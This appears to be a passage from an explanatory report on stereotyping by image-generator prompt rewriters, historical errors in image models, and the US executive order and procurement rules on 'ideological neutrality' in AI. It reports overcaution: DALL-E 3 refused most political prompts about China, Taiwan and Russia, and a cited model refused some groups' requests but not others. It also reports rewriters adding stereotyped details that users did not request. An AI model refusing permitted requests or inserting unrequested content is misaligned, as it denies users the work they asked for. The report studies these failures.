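The United States had the lowest score in all three systems, from 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom, at 0.24 to 0.35. A request that names no country therefore gets a description closest to the one for an American setting. Finland, in Finnish, had the highest score, up to 0.47, and Middle Eastern and North African countries scored nearly as high.

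A high score is not a fault in itself, because a living room in Cairo should differ from one in Chicago. Some of the gap may also come from language, since the American prompts were in English, like the originals, while the Finnish and Egyptian ones were translated.

The second score measures whether a system adds the same few words to everything about a place. The researchers listed the words each system added and picked out those it used often for one place and rarely for others.

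flattening = (share of the place's added vocabulary that is distinctive + share of its prompts that receive at least one of its ten most distinctive words) ÷ 2

If 18% of the words added for Switzerland are distinctive and 90% of the Swiss prompts get at least one of the top ten, the score is 0.54. The Swiss and Finnish settings scored highest, mostly around 0.5. The United States, Germany and Romania scored lowest on average.

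This table shows the five most distinctive additions in two of the systems.

| Setting | DALL-E 3 | Imagen 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Egypt | pyramid, palm, sphinx, desert, galabeya (a robe) | pyramid, koshary (a dish), palm, feluccas (boats), galabeyas |
| Finland, in Finnish | winter, snow, lake, northern, pine | pine, nordic, snow, birch, lake |
| Mexico | cactus, mariachi, sombrero, papel, picado | picado, papel, mariachi, colonial, talavera (pottery) |
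| Switzerland, in German | alps, chalet, alpine, snow, lake | alps, chalet, snow, alpine, valley |
| United States | skyscraper, suburban, eagle, lawn, picket | cab, suburban, brownstone, skyscraper, oak |

When DALL-E 3 rewrites a request, the details it adds often have nothing to do with what the user asked for. When asked for an opposition politician in Australia, it added the Sydney Opera House and a koala. When asked for a person doing sports in Egypt, it described a runner by the Nile with pyramids in the background.

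Urman and colleagues conclude that the systems mark and stereotype "non-Western and non-Anglophone" settings far more heavily. The scores fit "non-Anglophone" better than "non-Western", since Finland had the highest markedness and the Swiss and Finnish settings were the most flattened. The words used for Egypt and Saudi Arabia are probably more harmful, because they depict a desert and ancient monuments instead of a modern society, but neither score measures harm.

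The flattening score also has a weakness, because it is a simple average of the two shares, which lets a high share make up for a low one. The researchers regard a place as flattened only if both shares are high, and they chose the average to penalise places where one is high and the other low. Only 15–22% of the added vocabulary for the Swiss and Nordic settings was distinctive, so a stricter formula could have ranked them lower. Still, between 77% and 96% of the revised prompts for these settings contained at least one of the ten words.

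Lists of distinctive words will also look stereotypical for almost any country, because the method discards whatever the countries have in common. The researchers themselves judged which words were stereotypical, without asking people from all the places involved.

### Isolating the rewriting step

Rain in a generated picture of a London street could come from the revised prompt or from the image model, which was trained on many photographs of London. To separate these causes, Urman and colleagues used two image models that have no revision step, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. They gave each model both the original prompt and GPT-Image's revision, with every other setting the same, so any systematic difference between the pictures must come from the revision. They did this for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, using only English prompts so that language could not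 affect the result.

Another model described every picture, and the researchers counted words in the descriptions. These are some of the results for Flux.

| Setting | Word in the description | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | jack (as in Union Jack) | 11.7% | 39.8% |
| United Kingdom | rain | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Australia | desert | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| India | kurta | 7.8% | 16.7% |
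| United States | suburban | 1.8% | 12.9% |

With SDXL, the word "jack" rose from 1.8% to 17.9% of the British pictures. Across the four countries, 13 to 15 words per model became significantly more common with the revised prompts, and only one or two became less common.

These counts are good evidence that prompt revision causes some of the stereotyping. The study's broader scores are less convincing. Pictures from revised prompts were further in meaning from the plain versions with no place specified, but any added detail, cultural or not, could have that effect. With Flux, the typical shift was largest for the United States, the country the systems supposedly treat as the default. Several of the published flattening scores for these pictures are above 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares, so they must have been calculated differently.

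Image models add stereotypes of their own. Both models produced Indian markers such as the bindi, the dhoti and curry even from the original, unrevised prompts. In the three commercial systems, on average only 33% to 46% of the most distinctive words in descriptions of a place's pictures were also among the most distinctive in its revised prompts, so removing the revision step would leave much of the stereotyping in place.

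The researchers used only one rewriter in the experiment, GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model they chose partly for its price. They later ran a similar test on Switzerland with prompts in German, French and Italian. Revision again added cultural markers, including fondue and lederhosen.

In *Back to the Communities* (2025), people judged generated pictures of their own countries. The only Swiss German participant gave lower scores to pictures that showed Bavarian lederhosen as Swiss, but the Swiss French participants did not notice the mistake. A company that asked a few people from French-speaking Geneva to check its Swiss pictures could have missed it too. Several other groups also found their country mixed up with its neighbours.

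### Too much variety and too little

Gemini's historical pictures and WORLDVIEW's revised prompts misrepresent diversity in opposite ways. Google's tuning added ethnic variety to settings that had excluded it, such as the German army of the 1940s. The revision step in WORLDVIEW adds cultural markers the user didn't request and makes a varied country look uniform.

DALL-E 3 did both when it gave the family at the picnic five different ethnicities and put a koala behind the politician. Its ten most distinctive additions for mainland China included the names of six ethnic groups, among them Han, Uighur and Tibetan. This looks like the same push for variety, with Chinese ethnic groups in place of American racial categories.

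A single instruction is therefore unlikely to fix both errors. Telling a rewriter to respect the setting could have kept Gemini's Nazi soldiers white, but it might also encourage the rewriter to add pyramids behind the Egyptian runner. The system has to distinguish the features of a setting that are fixed from those that vary, which requires knowledge of the particular time and place.

WORLDVIEW also reports a problem similar to Gemini's other fault, excessive caution. DALL-E 3 refused 72% of the political prompts about mainland China, 66% of those about Taiwan and 50% of those about Russia, but less than 17% of those about English-speaking countries. Imagen 4 refused none, and GPT-Image's refusals were not strongly concentrated on particular places.

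### How image models picture the past

Image models make historical errors even without a rewriter. For *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) generated 30,000 images with three openly available models: Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell. Each prompt combined one of 100 activities with one of ten periods from the 17th century to the 21st, as in "a person listening to music in the 18th century", and each model generated ten images per prompt.

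The test for anachronisms used GPT-4o to list modern objects that might wrongly appear for each prompt, such as headphones. Three models that can read images then voted on whether each object was in the picture. Stable Diffusion 3 did worst, with anachronisms in 20% of its 19th-century pictures and 25% of those set in the 1930s. Anachronisms in the test included a vacuum cleaner in the 19th century and a laptop in the 1930s. The image generators seem to have followed the activity in the prompt more closely than the date, since people in modern photographs often listen to music through headphones.

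The detection method is only moderately reliable. It agreed with the majority of human judges on 75% of a sample of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures. If the judges found anachronisms in about a quarter of the pictures, a method that never reported any would have agreed with them about as often.

The models also imitated the visual media of each period. Of the 17th-century pictures, 93% of Stable Diffusion XL's looked like engravings and 88% of FLUX.1's looked like paintings. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion XL for photorealism, 83% of its 17th-century pictures still looked like engravings. This isn't a factual error, but it may lead viewers to picture the past as it appears in engravings.

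The Gemini dispute was about race, which is the hardest of these features to score. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić used software to classify the sex and race of the faces in the pictures, then compared the results with GPT-4o's estimates of what was plausible for each activity and period. By this measure, FLUX.1 showed too many men, even in scenes of cooking, and all three models generally showed too many white people. But GPT-4o's estimates are themselves guesses, and the researchers could check them only against statistics on education, farming and work since the 19th century, which covered gender and continent but not race. They present the estimates as a rough reference point and do not claim that pictures ought to match them.

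A prompt about "a person" in the 18th century names no country, so the correct mix of people is unclear. That makes it a different test from a prompt about a German soldier in 1943, where historians can say that Gemini was wrong without estimating any percentages.

*AnachroBench* (November 2026) gives reason for caution about using newer models to check pictures, though they might be more reliable than older ones. It tests image-reading models on original pictures and on versions edited to include anachronisms. The models identified the objects about as well in both, but were much worse at relating them to the historical setting when the picture contained an anachronism, and several open models had particular trouble. Two Gemini models scored highest when the researchers repeated the test on pictures edited by a different system, but Gemini had helped to select the pictures and objects, which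 may have favoured them.

### The American order on "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), that used pictures like Gemini's as evidence. The order describes an unnamed major model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and attributes these changes to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. Raghavan's account partly supports this explanation, since Google did aim for variety, but he attributes the historical errors to an oversight.

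The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into its output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can therefore meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing such judgments, for example by publishing the hidden instructions it gives the model.

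The order's first example concerns pictures, but its definition covers only models that generate "natural-language responses". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the guidance issued by the White House budget office in December 2025, does little to close this gap. Agencies that buy image tools must apply the guidance to their document requests only "where practicable".

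Agencies must ask every language model vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, user guides, and a way to report biased output. They can also request more, including the model's hidden instructions, bias test results, and details of any changes made to comply with another government's rules. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for putting the principles into its contracts.

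Agencies' rules have since diverged. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, spent 2026 drafting a standard contract clause. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies with major objections to the draft.

The final clause took effect on 19 October, and formal rulemaking is still to come, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that the clause dropped the ban on building in partisan judgments and most references to "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government can still test a model for "unsolicited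 ideological content" and suspend its use at any time.

The Pentagon has kept closer to the original wording. Its purchasing office sent out contract templates for both principles on 20 October and told staff that compliance is mandatory but that they may adapt the language to each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

### Can anyone test for neutrality?

At the signing, Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order itself is more careful. It says that the government should hesitate to regulate what private companies sell to the public, but as a customer has a duty not to buy tools that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. Gemini's pictures showed that a leading company could release a product with this kind of fault.

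Supporters can also cite a *Washington Post* analysis of text answers on about 29 sensitive issues, as reported in the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026). GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning answers 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, but never only the right-leaning side. These figures depend on how the newspaper classified the answers, and a one-sided answer is not always biased, since the evidence on some disputed questions favours one side.

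Software companies replied that they could not meet the draft requirements. An industry group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM told the GSA that the standards were vague and that language models can never be perfectly accurate because they produce probable answers. It asked for a standard of commercially reasonable efforts, and the final clause comes close to that. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Will (*‘Hallelujah’*, 2026) that the changes reflect how technically and contractually unworkable the original requirement is.

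Civil liberties groups worry more about who decides what counts as ideological. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing models for bias, but told Will that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people, and that officials could use the phrase to exclude companies whose output they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final clause leaves some room for such pressure, but less than earlier drafts did.

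An agency can test some parts of neutrality. The order criticizes a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of people of other races. An agency can check for this with pairs of requests that differ only in the group or party they name, a method that the budget office's guidance mentions. A model that refused every request would pass this test, so the agency would also have to count refusals. The agency can also test historical accuracy where the record is clear, as it is for the Founding Fathers.

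Other parts cannot be tested without first settling a political question. A picture of "a family" has to show particular people. An agency could generate a thousand such pictures and count the ethnicities, but to judge the result it would have to decide whether the mix should match the United States, the world or the users. The same choice between standards arises for text. Urman and colleagues deliberately avoid saying what an unstereotyped Finland would look like, and argue that researchers should work that out with the people concerned.

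The order's definition of DEI raises a similar difficulty because it includes "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. An accurate answer about the history of American housing might need to discuss systemic racism, and one official could call that answer truthful while another called it ideological. The budget office's version of the neutrality principle omits the words "such as DEI", which makes it more even-handed but no easier to test.

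Disclosure avoids some of these disputes because it doesn't require anyone to define a neutral picture. For image generators, publishing the standing instructions would not be enough, because the rewriter produces different text for every request. The companies would have to show users the revised prompt so that they could remove details they hadn't asked for, such as a koala added to a request for an Australian politician.
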